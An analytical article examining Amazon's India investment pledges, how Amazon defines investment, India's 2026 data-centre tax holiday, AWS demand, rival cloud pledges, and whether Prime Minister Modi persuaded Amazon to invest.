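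Much of the $15 billion had already been announced, as Reuters suspected. In October 2023 Amazon (2023) wrote that the $26 billion "includes the $12.7 billion" for AWS. Reuters gave the same plan as $12.9 billion because it converted from rupees at a different rate. Amazon did not say how much of the AWS plan was in the $15 billion, but the plan was for spending after 2022, so nearly all of it must be. The exception is whatever AWS spent in the first half of 2023, which Jassy may have included in the $11 billion. At an even pace, that would be about $800 million.

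The $15 billion therefore included only about $2.3 billion to $3.1 billion for shopping, delivery, video and everything else through 2030. Only this part was new to the public, and it was less than half of the $6.5 billion in the early reports.

### From $11 billion to $40 billion in 30 months

In December 2025, five years before the deadline for reaching $26 billion, Amazon said it had already invested nearly $40 billion in India.

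Amazon may have spent faster than planned. To get from $11 billion to $40 billion in two and a half years, it would have had to invest $11.6 billion a year, almost six times the $2 billion a year in its 2023 plan. The $48 billion pledge Jassy announced in New Delhi in June 2026 averages $9.6 billion a year, so it would then be a cut of about a sixth in annual investment.

Amazon's other figures make such a surge very unlikely. By the earlier estimate, AWS spent about $4.7 billion from 2023 to 2025, roughly $4 billion of it after June 2023. Amazon's other businesses would have had to spend about $25 billion in 30 months, or about $10 billion a year. But Amazon budgeted only $233 million for its Indian warehouses and delivery network in 2025.

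A wider definition explains the jump much better. The $40 billion figure comes from Keystone's study, and Amazon describes it as "including compensation to employees and the development of infrastructure", so it may cover other costs too. In January 2026 Amazon wrote that it had invested the money "across people, infrastructure, and technology". In a later list of what its Indian investments cover, Amazon added payments technology, tools for sellers and money for Indian content creators.

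The 2023 pledge cannot have counted all employees' pay. Using the same round numbers as for the $27 billion above, pay comes to $1.5 billion a year. The pledge left $2.3 billion to $3.1 billion for everything except AWS until 2030, and pay alone would have used that up in about two years.

If Jassy's $11 billion included the $3.7 billion from AWS, the total covered some running costs as well as capital spending from the start, because the AWS figure included both. Keystone's study probably added the pay of other workers, from packers to software engineers.

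If Amazon had followed its 2023 plan at an even pace, its total would have been about $16 billion by the end of 2025, $24 billion short of the new figure. Wages could account for most or all of that gap. If Amazon's Indian workforce grew steadily from almost nobody in 2010 to 120,000 in 2025, it averaged 60,000 people over 16 years, or 960,000 years of work.

| Assumed average cost per employee per year | Total pay, 2010–2025 | Share of the $24 billion gap |
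|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9.6 billion | 40% |
| $15,000 | $14.4 billion | 60% |
| $20,000 | $19.2 billion | 80% |
| $25,000 | $24 billion | 100% |

An average of $25,000 would be extremely high for warehouse staff but is not unusual for software engineers, and Amazon employs many of them in India. Meyer reported in 2016 that the company was building a software development centre in Hyderabad that would be its largest outside the United States. If the true average was lower, rents, television production or faster spending could account for the rest, and AWS, at least, seems to have sped up its spending.

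The starting year also suggests a new method. Amazon now counts from 2010, three years before Amazon.in opened, and publishes similar totals for other regions. Keystone Strategy puts the total for Europe since 2010 at more than €320 billion, including €55 billion in 2024. The $40 billion for India looks more like part of this series than an update of Jassy's $11 billion.

Amazon does not appear to have publicly reconciled the two totals, so it would be wrong to say that the company met its $26 billion pledge five years early. Assuming an even pace of investment, it had invested an estimated $16 billion as counted in 2023, with about $10 billion still to go.

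Amazon presumably uses the wider definition for the $48 billion too, because it adds that figure to the $40 billion to get its cumulative total. By the estimates above, Amazon had invested about $31.6 billion outside the cloud business by the end of 2025, but only about $7.6 billion of that, or 24%, would have counted under the 2023 definition. If the proportion stayed the same, the $27 billion for shopping, delivery and other businesses would shrink to between $6 billion and $7 billion, which is close to the high-cost estimate for five years of new warehouses and delivery stations. This match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because both figures depend on several assumptions.

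### What company accounts and FDI statistics would show

Amazon runs its Indian businesses through several companies, each of which must file accounts with the government. The best known, Amazon Seller Services, operates the marketplace. It lost 4,854 crore rupees in the year to March 2023, up from 3,649 crore the year before, according to Mondal (2024) in *Amazon hurting small retailers*. At the exchange rates of the time, the losses were roughly $600 million and $490 million.

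These losses give only a sense of scale, because they do not measure investment and they leave out AWS and Amazon's other Indian companies. Investment of $11.6 billion a year would be about 19 times the marketplace company's loss in the last financial year before the 2023 pledge. If Amazon had spent that much from mid-2023, its Indian companies' accounts for the following two years should show a very large rise in assets, losses or both.

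No single record matches Amazon's definition of investment:

| Record | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New share capital | Money that the parent company pays into an Indian company for shares | Spending paid for by Indian customers or by loans |
| Fixed assets | Buildings, servers and equipment, less wear and age | Wages, and assets that landlords and contractors own |
| Revenue | Mainly sellers' fees, in the marketplace company's case | The full price of the goods that sellers sell |
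| Net loss | Costs above income in one year | The cost of new assets, except the part charged to that year |
| Official FDI | Foreign share capital, profits kept in the business and loans from the parent | Wages and other costs paid from Indian income |

A simplified example shows how much these measures can differ. An American company puts 1,000 crore rupees into its Indian subsidiary. The subsidiary spends 400 crore on warehouse equipment and uses 600 crore to cover a loss. It also pays 900 crore in wages, mostly out of the fees it collects from sellers. The government records 1,000 crore of FDI. The subsidiary's accounts show 400 crore of new assets and a loss of 600 crore. Amazon's definition includes both the equipment and the wages, so by that definition the investment is at least 1,300 crore. All of these figures are correct, but only the 1,000 crore came from abroad.

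Software centres widen the difference. When engineers in Hyderabad write code for Amazon's worldwide business, the parent typically pays its Indian subsidiary for the work. That money comes from abroad, but Indian statisticians count it as payment for exported services, not as FDI. India can still gain as much from a well-paid engineer as from a warehouse.

National FDI figures are another way to check whether spending surged. India received roughly $45 billion to $50 billion a year in foreign share capital from all companies in the financial years 2023–24 and 2024–25. If Amazon had brought in $11.6 billion a year from abroad as share capital, it would have supplied about a quarter of that total. Most of the $40 billion was much more likely ordinary spending in India, a good part of it paid for by Indian customers.

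The regular FDI tables do not show how much Amazon brought in, because they group money by industry and by the country it came from directly. Money that an American company sends through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, appears as Singaporean investment. The share capital in Amazon's company filings is a better source, but a researcher would have to trace any transfers between the Indian companies to avoid counting the same money twice.

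Annual accounts cannot yet confirm spending after the June 2026 pledge. The Indian financial year ends in March, so the first accounts to cover that period will be for the year to March 2027, and companies usually file several months later. Share issues are an earlier sign, since Indian companies have to report them within weeks. Even a large share issue would be hard to interpret, because the company could use the money for data centres, for Amazon Now's losses or to repay a loan. AWS can also pay for servers without a share issue.

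### The claim to be India's largest foreign investor

Jassy called Amazon "one of the biggest investors in India" in June 2023. By December 2025 the company was calling itself the largest, with a footnote that limited Keystone's finding to "publicly available data". In its June 2026 announcement, Amazon repeated the claim without the footnote.

Because of this limit, a company that publishes a cumulative total of its spending on wages, buildings and technology since 2010 will rank above one that spent just as much but published no such total. Keystone could reasonably have found that no other company had published a larger figure, but that would not show that no other company had invested more.

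Counting pay as investment also makes large investors of companies that people rarely think of that way. The consulting firm Accenture employs roughly 300,000 people in India. At an assumed $15,000 each per year, it would spend $4.5 billion a year on pay and pass $40 billion in about nine years. Other foreign technology firms also have very large Indian workforces. If Amazon's total includes pay and its rivals' totals do not, the ranking mostly reflects that difference in accounting.

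Amazon's lead on the narrower 2023 measure is doubtful for a different reason. Walmart agreed to pay $16 billion for about 77% of Flipkart in 2018, more than the $11 billion that Amazon said it had invested in India by 2023. Most of Walmart's money went to Flipkart's existing shareholders and only about $2 billion went into the business, so the comparison is unfair to Amazon in one respect. Official statistics on FDI into India may also exclude the purchase, because Flipkart's parent company was in Singapore.

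Amazon is clearly among the largest foreign investors in India and may be the largest by some measures, but the available evidence does not show more than that. A fair comparison would use the foreign capital each company brought into India over the same years.

### Goyal's criticism

On 21 August 2024, at the launch of a report on e-commerce and jobs, India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that Indians celebrate when Amazon announces a billion-dollar investment but forget that the money had to cover a loss. "They made a billion-dollar loss in their balance sheet that year", he said, according to the news site ThePrint.

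Goyal also said that Amazon had paid 1,000 crore rupees to "professionals", and suggested that it had hired the best lawyers so that nobody could fight a case against it. He implied that a loss of 6,000 crore rupees in one year was a sign of predatory pricing.

Goyal had made this complaint before, in January 2020. A day after Bezos announced $1 billion for small businesses, Goyal said Amazon "may have put in a billion dollars" and welcomed an investigation into its pricing (Fortune (2020)).

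Kalra and Acharya, who reported the 2024 speech for Reuters, wrote that Goyal gave no evidence for his claim about the losses and that Amazon did not respond to their requests for comment. His figures were also imprecise. At the August 2024 exchange rate, 6,000 crore rupees was about $715 million, not $1 billion, and it was well above the marketplace company's loss of 4,854 crore rupees for the year to March 2023. He may have been referring to an earlier year or to the combined losses of several Amazon companies.

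Still, the accounts make his basic point plausible for the older pledges. The marketplace company lost about $1.1 billion in two years. If it lost an average of $500 million a year from mid-2014 to mid-2023, its losses would total $4.5 billion, over 60% of the roughly $7.3 billion that Amazon had invested outside AWS by then. The parent had to cover those losses, and parent companies usually do that by buying new shares in the subsidiary.

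Money that covers a loss can still benefit India. It may have paid couriers, landlords and packers, and shoppers may have received some of it as discounts. Part of a loss can also come from buying assets. If a company buys conveyor belts for 100 crore rupees and expects them to last ten years, it typically records a cost of 10 crore each year, which adds to its reported loss. New delivery networks also tend to lose money until enough customers use them.

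To prove Goyal's accusation of predatory pricing, a regulator would have to compare Amazon's prices with its costs and establish its motive. The size of the loss alone is not enough evidence, since a company can lose as much by building too many warehouses or running them badly.

Within a day, on 22 August, Goyal said "We are not against online at all" and that India wanted FDI and technology, according to The Week's *Goyal says not against e-commerce platforms but want them to be fair* (2024). He asked online platforms to be "fair and honest" and to stop their algorithms from steering customers' choices. Nandi, in Business Standard, described this as a softer position, though Goyal did not withdraw what he had said about the losses.

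That December, in a written answer on quick commerce to the upper house of parliament, Goyal treated predatory pricing as a matter for the Competition Commission and named the Enforcement Directorate as the authority for breaches of the FDI rules (Rajya Sabha (2024)). This was more careful than his August speech because it left the accusations to bodies that can demand a company's records.

In January 2026 Amazon described its Indian investment as "long-term capital deployed at scale", a very different account from Goyal's. But Amazon's definition of investment gives some support to his complaint. It includes employees' pay, so the total counts wages that contributed to the company's losses, and "long-term capital" does not describe routine wages well.

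## Tax rules, demand and rival pledges

Amazon had reasons to increase its cloud investment in India in 2026 regardless of what Jassy and Modi discussed. India had just given foreign cloud companies a long tax exemption, AWS's Indian sales were growing by about a fifth a year, and large rivals had announced their own data centres.

### The tax holiday until 2047

India's February 2026 budget exempted from tax some of the income of foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres. The exemption runs for 21 tax years, from 2026–27 to 2046–47, according to the government explainer *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (Press Information Bureau, 2026).

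India taxes foreign companies on profits from business they do in the country, so a company that served a German bank from servers in Mumbai could not be sure that India wouldn't tax its German income. The measure addressed this uncertainty. Vaibhav Gupta of the tax firm Dhruva Advisers said the announcement "lends stability" to such companies' tax position, according to GDN Online's *Tax relief for foreign firms using local data centres*.

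The legal text, which TaxGuru reproduces, exempts income that a foreign company earns in India "by way of procuring data centre services". In its February form it set these main conditions:

- The government has approved both the foreign company and the data centre by official notification.
- An Indian company owns and operates the data centre.
- The foreign company owns and operates none of the data centre's equipment.
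- The foreign company sells to users in India only through an Indian reseller.

The Indian company that runs the data centre can be a subsidiary of the foreign company. Tax officials normally check the prices that related companies charge each other, because a group could move profit abroad by underpaying its Indian subsidiary. The budget offered a "safe harbour", under which officials accept the price without detailed checking if the subsidiary declares a profit of 15% on its costs.

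### A worked example

Suppose a foreign cloud company uses a data centre that its Indian subsidiary runs at a cost of 100 crore rupees a year. The subsidiary adds the 15% margin and charges 115 crore. The foreign company sells 200 crore of services to customers abroad and 60 crore to an Indian reseller, and has 45 crore of other costs. The reseller sells what it bought to Indian customers for 66 crore and spends 3 crore on staff and billing.

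| Company | Income (crore rupees) | Costs (crore rupees) | Profit (crore rupees) | Indian tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian data centre company | 115 | 100 | 15 | Taxable |
| Foreign cloud company | 260 | 160 | 100 | Exempt, on the wider reading below |
| Indian reseller | 66 | 63 | 3 | Taxable |

India would tax 18 crore of the group's total profit of 118 crore. At an assumed rate of 25%, the bill is 4.5 crore.

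The tax treatment of the 60 crore that the foreign company receives from the reseller is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* reported that the exemption does not apply to services for Indian customers. The tax publisher Taxmann reads the exemption more widely. In a similar example, Taxmann's *[Analysis] Finance Bill 2026* (2026) treats the foreign company's sale to the reseller as exempt and only the reseller's own income as taxable. It adds that income from customers abroad would generally fall outside Indian tax anyway.

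The wording of the law supports Taxmann's reading. It exempts "any income" of the relevant kind and makes an Indian reseller a condition of the exemption, which would be odd if sales through that reseller were not exempt. The government's explainer says the reseller rule keeps domestic transactions "within the tax net", but that is true on either reading because the reseller pays tax on its own profit. The exemption therefore appears to cover the foreign company's share of income from sales to Indian customers, but not the Indian companies' shares.

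If India taxed the foreign company on its reseller income, and profit were spread evenly over its sales, about 23 crore of its profit would become taxable. At 35%, India's basic rate for foreign companies, that would add roughly 8 crore to the 4.5 crore bill. A tax treaty could still protect the company, as it does in Taxmann's example of a firm based in Singapore.

### What the holiday is worth to Amazon

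Amazon already has Indian companies in both roles the law requires. One sells AWS services to Indian customers. Another, Amazon Data Services India, holds data centre assets, and its accounts give some idea of what the 15% margin would change.

In the year to March 2025 this company had sales of 8,749 crore rupees, according to Tofler's *Amazon Data Services India Private Limited* (2026). Its profit was 18.7% of its costs before interest, or 12.4% if interest counts as a cost. The new 15% margin lies between the two. On the first measure, it would have cut the company's taxable profit by about 270 crore rupees and, at a 25% rate, its tax bill by about $8 million. On the second, the tax bill would have risen. Either way, the safe harbour is worth more to Amazon as protection against a dispute than as a tax cut.

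The exemption for the foreign company could be worth much more, but Amazon has not published what its foreign companies earn from the Indian regions. The benefit would be clearest if AWS used Mumbai and Hyderabad to serve customers abroad. It could plausibly serve the Gulf this way, since the Gulf is close to Mumbai by cable. In April 2026 Deccan Herald carried a headline about drone activity disrupting AWS's region in Bahrain, which might lead customers there to want a backup elsewhere. Amazon has not given this as a reason for expanding in India.

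When Jassy announced the extra $13 billion, it was unclear whether Amazon's data centres would qualify for the tax holiday. In late April a finance ministry official, Balasubramanian Krishnamurthy, was still promising to "try to provide as much certainty as we can", according to Bloomberg Law's *India to Provide Clarity on Data Center Tax Holiday Eligibility* (2026). The requirement that an Indian company own the data centre was a particular problem for Amazon, which rents many of its buildings outside the United States.

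The government removed that problem with a bill introduced on 4 August. It extended the exemption to data centres that an Indian company leases and operates, and dropped the need for official notification (PRS Legislative Research, *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*). The ownership rule changed after complaints that it was too restrictive, according to TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. The bill became law on 17 August and applies from 1 April 2026 (Rao, *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026*).

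Taxmann argued in February that a foreign company would lose the exemption if it put its own servers in a leased building, and the August changes did not remove that condition. To keep the exemption, Amazon would need its Indian subsidiary to hold the servers. The subsidiary probably does so already, because in the year to March 2025 it wrote off about a fifth of the average value of its tangible assets, far too fast for a company that owned mainly land and buildings.

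The tax holiday was a good reason to invest more in India, but it probably wasn't the main one. Amazon had promised its first $35 billion, including about $8 billion for cloud and AI, almost two months before the budget. The rules that suited its rented buildings came almost eight weeks after the June pledge. Amazon may have expected them, though, especially if Jassy and Modi discussed tax breaks, as one press report said.

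### Demand for AWS in India

AWS's Indian sales company had revenue of 20,332 crore rupees, or about $2.4 billion, in the year to March 2026. Suryamurthy (2026) reported in *Amazon Eyes Bigger India Bet After FDI Shift* that this was 22% more than the year before. Growth had been 15% in the previous year, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft India revenue jumps 27 percent in FY25*.

Revenue growth accelerated in the latest year, but only back to its usual pace. Revenue had grown by an average of almost 23% a year since the year to March 2022, when it was 8,956 crore rupees. Growth was slower in dollars because the rupee fell.

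The company's net profit fell from 282 crore to 242 crore. Suryamurthy links the fall to higher investment, but this company mainly sells services, and Amazon Data Services India holds most of the data centre assets. A profit of just over 1% of revenue is normal enough for a reseller and is little guide to how profitable AWS is in India.

At its Bengaluru summit in April, AWS presented several large Indian customers. The payments company Paytm uses AWS to serve more than 350 million registered users. Physics Wallah, an online education company, has run 200 to 250 live classes a day on AWS since 2020. The chief technology officer of Swiggy, which competes with Amazon in quick commerce, demonstrated an AI agent that searches for food, compares dishes and pays for the order. Such an agent can call an AI model several times per order, while an order that a customer places by hand in an app might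 not use one at all.

The AI company Anthropic, which has the $100 billion contract with AWS described earlier, said at the same summit that India was the second-largest market for its Claude app. This is good evidence that Indians use AI heavily, but weaker evidence that AWS needs to build in India, since Anthropic can serve Indian users from data centres abroad.

Amazon does not publish its share of the Indian cloud market, and it is hard to infer from company accounts. Storyboard18 estimated Microsoft India's services revenue at 21,186 crore rupees in the year to March 2025, against 16,789 crore for AWS India. But Microsoft's figure covers more than its Azure cloud business, so the comparison does not show which company is ahead in cloud.

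### What Jassy told CNBC-TV18

Jassy attributed the extra $13 billion to demand. He told Shereen Bhan of the Indian business channel CNBC-TV18 that the money would be "largely AWS and cloud and AI" and called the pace of AI's growth in India "really remarkable". He did not mention tax or Modi in that answer. The interview transcript is titled *AI Will Replace Some Jobs, But Create New Ones Too* (2026).

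He also said that AWS had "hundreds of thousands of customers" in India and that both AI and its older cloud services were growing substantially there. He said much of the additional $13 billion was related to that growth.

Jassy probably recorded the interview before he met Modi. He told Bhan that Amazon had announced the expansion of Amazon Now to 300 cities "today", and Amazon made that announcement on 24 June. If he recorded the interview that day, the company had decided on the $13 billion by the day before the meeting.

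The accounts partly support Jassy's explanation. By his figures, AWS's worldwide revenue grew 28% in the quarter before the interview, faster than its Indian revenue grew over the year to March. Growth in India may have sped up in the final months of that year, but the annual figures do not show it outpacing the rest of AWS. India is also still a small market for AWS, with revenue of $2.4 billion, about 1.6% of the worldwide annual rate of $150 billion that he quoted. That share is close to the 2% of Amazon's capital spending that the Indian cloud plan represents.

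AWS's AI revenue in India is probably smaller still. Jassy put its AI business at over $15 billion a year worldwide, a tenth of AWS's total. If the proportion is the same in India, AI brings in around $240 million a year there. Amazon is therefore building mostly for customers it expects to have. Jassy said that AWS in general has to pay for buildings, chips and network equipment before it can charge customers for them.

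The pledge averages $4.2 billion a year for cloud and AI, nearly twice AWS India's current annual revenue. If that revenue kept growing at 22% a year and the exchange rate held, it would pass $4.2 billion in the year to March 2029. At 15% a year, it would take until the year to March 2031, after the pledge period ends.

AWS had also begun to invest faster well before June 2026. Amazon Data Services India added about 14,000 crore rupees (around $1.7 billion) of fixed assets, net of depreciation, in the year to March 2025, up from about 5,300 crore the year before. The larger figure may include the value of leases. The company's shareholders put in 9,760 crore of new share capital in the same year. The pledged $4.2 billion a year is still about two and a half times the 2025 pace.

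### The rival pledges

Google was the first large American cloud company to announce its current Indian plan, in October 2025. Microsoft followed on 9 December, a day before Amazon pledged $35 billion. In February 2026 the Indian conglomerates Adani and Reliance announced much larger sums within days of each other, around the time of an international AI summit in New Delhi.

| Company | Amount | Period | Yearly average | Purpose and place | Power capacity |
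|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AI and cloud only) | Over $21 billion | 2026–2030 | $4.2 billion | Expansion of its Mumbai and Hyderabad regions | Not published |
| Google | $15 billion | 2026–2030 | $3 billion | AI data centre campus at Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh | About 1 gigawatt at first |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | 2026–2029 | $4.4 billion | Cloud and AI, training and running costs, with a new region in Hyderabad | Not published |
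| Reliance | $110 billion | Seven years | $15.7 billion | AI data centres and related infrastructure, centred on Jamnagar, Gujarat | Several gigawatts, with the first 120 megawatts due in late 2026 |
| Adani | $100 billion | To 2035 | $10 billion | AI data centres running on renewable power, at several sites | Target of 5 gigawatts, up from 2 |

The Amazon figure comparable to Google's and Microsoft's plans is $21 billion. That makes Amazon's plan the largest of the three, but slightly smaller per year than Microsoft's, which covers a shorter period. Using the full $48 billion would make Amazon appear to be investing more than Google and Microsoft combined.

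Even this comparison is rough. Microsoft's figure includes training and running costs, and Amazon's may include running costs too. Google's partners at Visakhapatnam include an Adani joint venture, so Adani's $100 billion may cover some of the same campus, and adding the five pledges could count those buildings twice.

The Indian totals should also be treated with caution because they are so large. According to the official explainer of 14 February, nearly $70 billion of data centre investment was under way in India and a further $90 billion had been announced. Adani and Reliance announced another $210 billion the following week. Whether Reliance builds its first 120 megawatts will be a better test of its plan than the $110 billion it announced.

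### Why the pledges came so close together

The tax holiday cannot explain all the pledges. Google, Microsoft and Amazon made their 2025 pledges before the budget, though they may have known that the government was considering a change. Adani and Reliance cannot claim the exemption because they are Indian companies, but they could gain from it by running data centres for foreign companies that can.

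Worldwide demand for AI computing is a more plausible common cause. Data centres made up more than a fifth of the value of all new foreign investment projects announced in 2025, according to UN trade figures in the government's explainer. Amazon has also been raising its investment plans in other countries, including to 33.7 billion euros in Spain, where India's tax law and prime minister had no influence. Because Amazon is increasing its spending in many countries, it would probably have done so in India even without the tax law or the prime minister's influence.

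Rivalry probably affected when companies announced their pledges and how large the headline figures were. An announcement can help a cloud company win business, because a bank choosing where to keep its records for ten years will want a supplier with room to grow. It also helps the company deal with governments that control land and permits. Companies therefore have reason to quote the largest total they can defend.

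Competition for attention is a less convincing explanation for the spending itself, because Amazon's data centre company had already increased its investment in the year to March 2025, before any of these pledges. The companies are most likely building to meet demand, with rivalry explaining why they announced their plans within a few months of one another.

### Limits on chips, power and trade

If all the companies build at once, they will compete for the same supplies, including the most advanced AI chips, which come from a few designers and factories abroad. Amazon is better placed than Reliance or Adani because, like Google, it has its own AI chips, called Trainium. But it also has to divide each new batch between its data centres in India, America and Europe.

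Supplying power to India's new data centres is mainly a local problem. India had about 1,280 megawatts of cloud data centre capacity in early 2026 and could have four to five times as much by 2030, according to industry estimates in the official explainer. If those data centres were as efficient as AWS's in Mumbai, they would draw roughly 7,000 to 9,000 megawatts from the grid at full load. India's peak electricity demand is around 250,000 megawatts, so the country as a whole could supply that much. But delivering enough power to a few cities requires new lines and substations, which can take longer to build than the data centres.

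The pledges may also exceed what the market can absorb. The industry forecast implies 3,800 to 5,100 megawatts of new capacity by 2030. Google's first gigawatt and the three that Adani wants to add would provide most of that, leaving little for Amazon, Microsoft and Reliance. Adani has until 2035 to build, which leaves the others somewhat more room, but either demand will have to grow faster than forecast or some of these companies will build less than they announced.

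India's relations with the United States affect both chip supply and tax. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to India and many other countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, but a future rule could delay the projects of every company in the table that depends on American chips. Tariffs seem to matter less. The United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all made their pledges while those tariffs were in force.

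India could apply pressure of its own in a dispute by making the tax holiday, which benefits large American companies, less generous. The August law lets the government set further conditions for data centres by issuing rules, so it could tighten the conditions without asking parliament to amend the act. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian research group, argues that India has weakened its position in trade talks by giving American companies concessions without getting anything in return, Suryamurthy reported. The group was discussing July's change to the rules on export stock, not the tax holiday.

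## Modi's part in the commitment

On 4 July 2026, The Next Web wrote that Modi had "secured $48 billion from Amazon". Amazon had announced $35 billion of that in December, so he could not have secured all of it when he met Jassy in June. Modi's government had made India a more attractive place to run data centres, which may have influenced the remaining $13 billion, but there is no good evidence that he persuaded Amazon to invest it.

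### Where the claim came from

The Next Web made the claim in the introductory lines of its article, adding that the money came "after a direct meeting with CEO Jassy". Further down, it wrote only that Jassy had met Modi in late June and announced the investment. It quoted nobody at Amazon or in the Indian government on how the company reached its decision.

Other outlets ran very similar stories within days. Also on 4 July, the Greek broadcaster Skai wrote of personal "charm offensives" by Modi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and credited the American business channel CNBC. Νιάκα (2026), in *Μακρόν και Μόντι πολιορκούν τις Big Tech*, covered the same topic for a Greek financial site the next day. Her article and AI Magazine's *Why Leaders Like Modi & Macron Are Bidding for AI Investment* (2026) share small details, such as Macron offering the Japanese investment company SoftBank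 3 gigawatts of power instead of 2.

A Chinese version of the story, 金融界's *抢滩AI赛道！马克龙莫迪高规格接待AI巨头，软银投数百亿亚马逊砸2100亿建AI基建* (2026), is labelled as AI-generated and gives Amazon's pledge as $480 billion, ten times the actual amount. It also dates the meeting to "last Thursday", although it appeared on 6 July, 11 days after the meeting. That date would have been correct in the week after the meeting, so the site probably took the phrase from an article written then.

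CNBC is the most likely common source for these stories, though The Next Web named no source. The first-hand reporting in them is about France. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, described how Macron had approached him. On Amazon, The Next Web, AI Magazine and the Chinese site repeat only that the meeting with Modi took place, the size of the pledge and, in two cases, that Modi was pleased. Pairing Modi with Macron made the evidence for Modi's influence look as strong as the evidence for Macron's.

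Reports also described Modi's role differently. The Chinese site wrote that he "welcomed" the investment, which was his own word, and AI Magazine wrote that he thanked Jassy for it. The Next Web made the strongest claim, that he "secured" it.

### What Modi and Jassy said

In the very short official Indian account, published by PMIndia, Modi described "a great meeting", welcomed "Amazon's record $48 billion investment" and predicted new opportunities for young people. He did not claim to have brought the investment about. Politicians rarely understate their part in good news, so this is mild evidence that he did not bring it about, although he may have been being polite to a guest.

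Amazon wrote that Jassy announced the additional $13 billion and thanked Modi "for his leadership". Jassy also said he was inspired by Modi's vision of a "Viksit and Atmanirbhar Bharat", a developed and self-reliant India. But when he explained the investment, he cited strong demand across Amazon's Indian businesses and a wish to help the country meet its priorities.

Jassy was just as complimentary to reporters afterwards, calling Modi's vision over the previous 12 years "just remarkable", ANI reported. He described India as one of Amazon's most important growth markets, according to The Hitavada's *Amazon to invest $13 bn more in India* (2026). His praise was general, and he did not say that Modi had asked for more money or changed his mind.

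Amazon wrote that Jassy announced $13 billion, while Modi welcomed $48 billion in his post. Anyone who read only Modi's post could easily conclude that the whole amount was new.

In their accounts of the meeting, neither Amazon nor the Prime Minister's Office said who had asked for it or named any other minister Jassy saw. The meeting was part of a longer visit. The day before, Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon CEO Visits India, Projects 300-City Quick-Commerce Expansion* (2026), an Associated Press report, said Jassy was in India to meet leaders, employees and entrepreneurs and was expected to travel to Delhi that week. Either side could plausibly have proposed the meeting, since the head of a company with about 120,000 employees in India has good reason to call on the prime minister, and Modi often receives visiting executives.

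### Whether they discussed tax breaks

AI Magazine wrote that India's long-term tax breaks for large cloud companies "were discussed with Amazon's Andy recently". It gave no source, and neither Amazon nor Modi's office mentioned tax. The article was also careless elsewhere, converting SoftBank's €75 billion to $81 billion when Bloomberg had put it at $87 billion. It may have merged two separate facts, that India offers tax breaks and that Modi met Jassy.

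Still, tax would have been a natural subject for Modi and Jassy, because it was not yet clear in late June whether Amazon's rented data centres would qualify for the tax holiday. If they discussed it, Jassy may well have been the one asking for something. A bill settled the matter in August, but this is weak evidence that he succeeded, because a finance ministry official had already promised clearer rules in April.

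### Three announcements compared

Amazon has made three large pledges to India since Jassy became chief executive. He announced two of them when he met Modi, but Amazon announced the largest at its own event.

| Date | Occasion | New money in the pledge | What was already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Jassy met Modi in Washington | $15 billion | AWS's $12.7 billion plan, nearly all of it part of the $15 billion |
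| December 2025 | Amazon's Smbhav Summit in New Delhi | More than $35 billion | The unspent part of the 2023 pledge |
| June 2026 | Jassy met Modi in New Delhi | $13 billion | The $35 billion pledge |

The Washington meeting took place on the last day of a trip on which Modi also met Tim Cook of Apple, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Reuters reported that Modi urged global companies to "Make in India". He and Jassy talked about start-ups, jobs, exports, digitisation and helping small businesses compete abroad.

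Modi met several technology chiefs in 2025, the year of the $35 billion pledge. AI Magazine and 金融界 both name Nadella, Pichai and Lip-Bu Tan of Intel, and neither names anyone from Amazon. The lists may be incomplete, and Amazon executives could have met Modi or his officials privately. But the company evidently did not need a public meeting with him to make its largest pledge to India.

Among the older pledges, Jeff Bezos promised $3 billion in 2016 at a gala that Modi attended, but Amazon did not make its 2014 and 2020 pledges at meetings with him. Since 2014, Amazon has announced about $31 billion in pledges with Modi present and $38 billion without him. These totals count some money twice, because the unspent part of the 2023 pledge went into the 2025 one, but they provide no evidence that Amazon pledges more when Modi is there.

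The $35 billion included what was left of the 2023 pledge from the Washington meeting, about $10 billion by the earlier estimate. This is only a weak reason to give Modi some credit for the $35 billion too, so it adds little support to The Next Web's claim. Most of the 2023 pledge was AWS money that the company had announced before Jassy met Modi.

### Whether Modi persuaded Amazon

Modi persuaded Amazon only if he changed its plans, either by asking for a larger investment or by convincing the company to put money in India that it would have spent elsewhere. The best evidence that he did is indirect. He clearly spends a lot of time courting technology executives, and it would be surprising if that never affected a decision.

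Modi's biggest effort was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five-day event brought together heads of state and the chief executives of large technology companies, and ended with what the headline called a "$200 billion boost". The German broadcaster DW reported that Modi presented India as a central player in AI, and published a group photograph of him with leading AI executives. According to The Next Web, he also held separate meetings with 16 heads of AI start-ups, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

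Modi was still making the same case a week before he saw Jassy. On 18 June he met business leaders in Paris and spoke of "tremendous opportunities" in India, according to IANS's *PM Modi meets top CEOs, highlights tremendous opportunities in India* (2026). India was the partner country for AI at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair where more than 80 Indian companies had stands.

None of these reports describes a request to Amazon. The investments that follow Modi's meetings are also weak evidence of his influence, because he tends to meet the heads of companies that already have plans for India. A company about to invest has more reason to seek a meeting, and the government has more reason to grant one. A fair test would include executives who met him and invested nothing, but such meetings rarely make the news.

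The June meeting itself is very unlikely to have changed Amazon's plan. Jassy seems to have told a television interviewer about the $13 billion the day before. On the day of the meeting, Amazon published a statement that gave the cloud total for 2026 to 2030 and named the cities where it would expand. Companies don't normally approve and plan an investment of that size within hours.

Modi, his ministers or his diplomats could have influenced Amazon between the December pledge and Jassy's visit. This is the most plausible way Modi could have persuaded the company, but there is no direct evidence of it. Jassy did not mention any such influence when he praised Modi in public, although doing so would have been easy and would have pleased Modi.

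### The contrast with Macron and SoftBank

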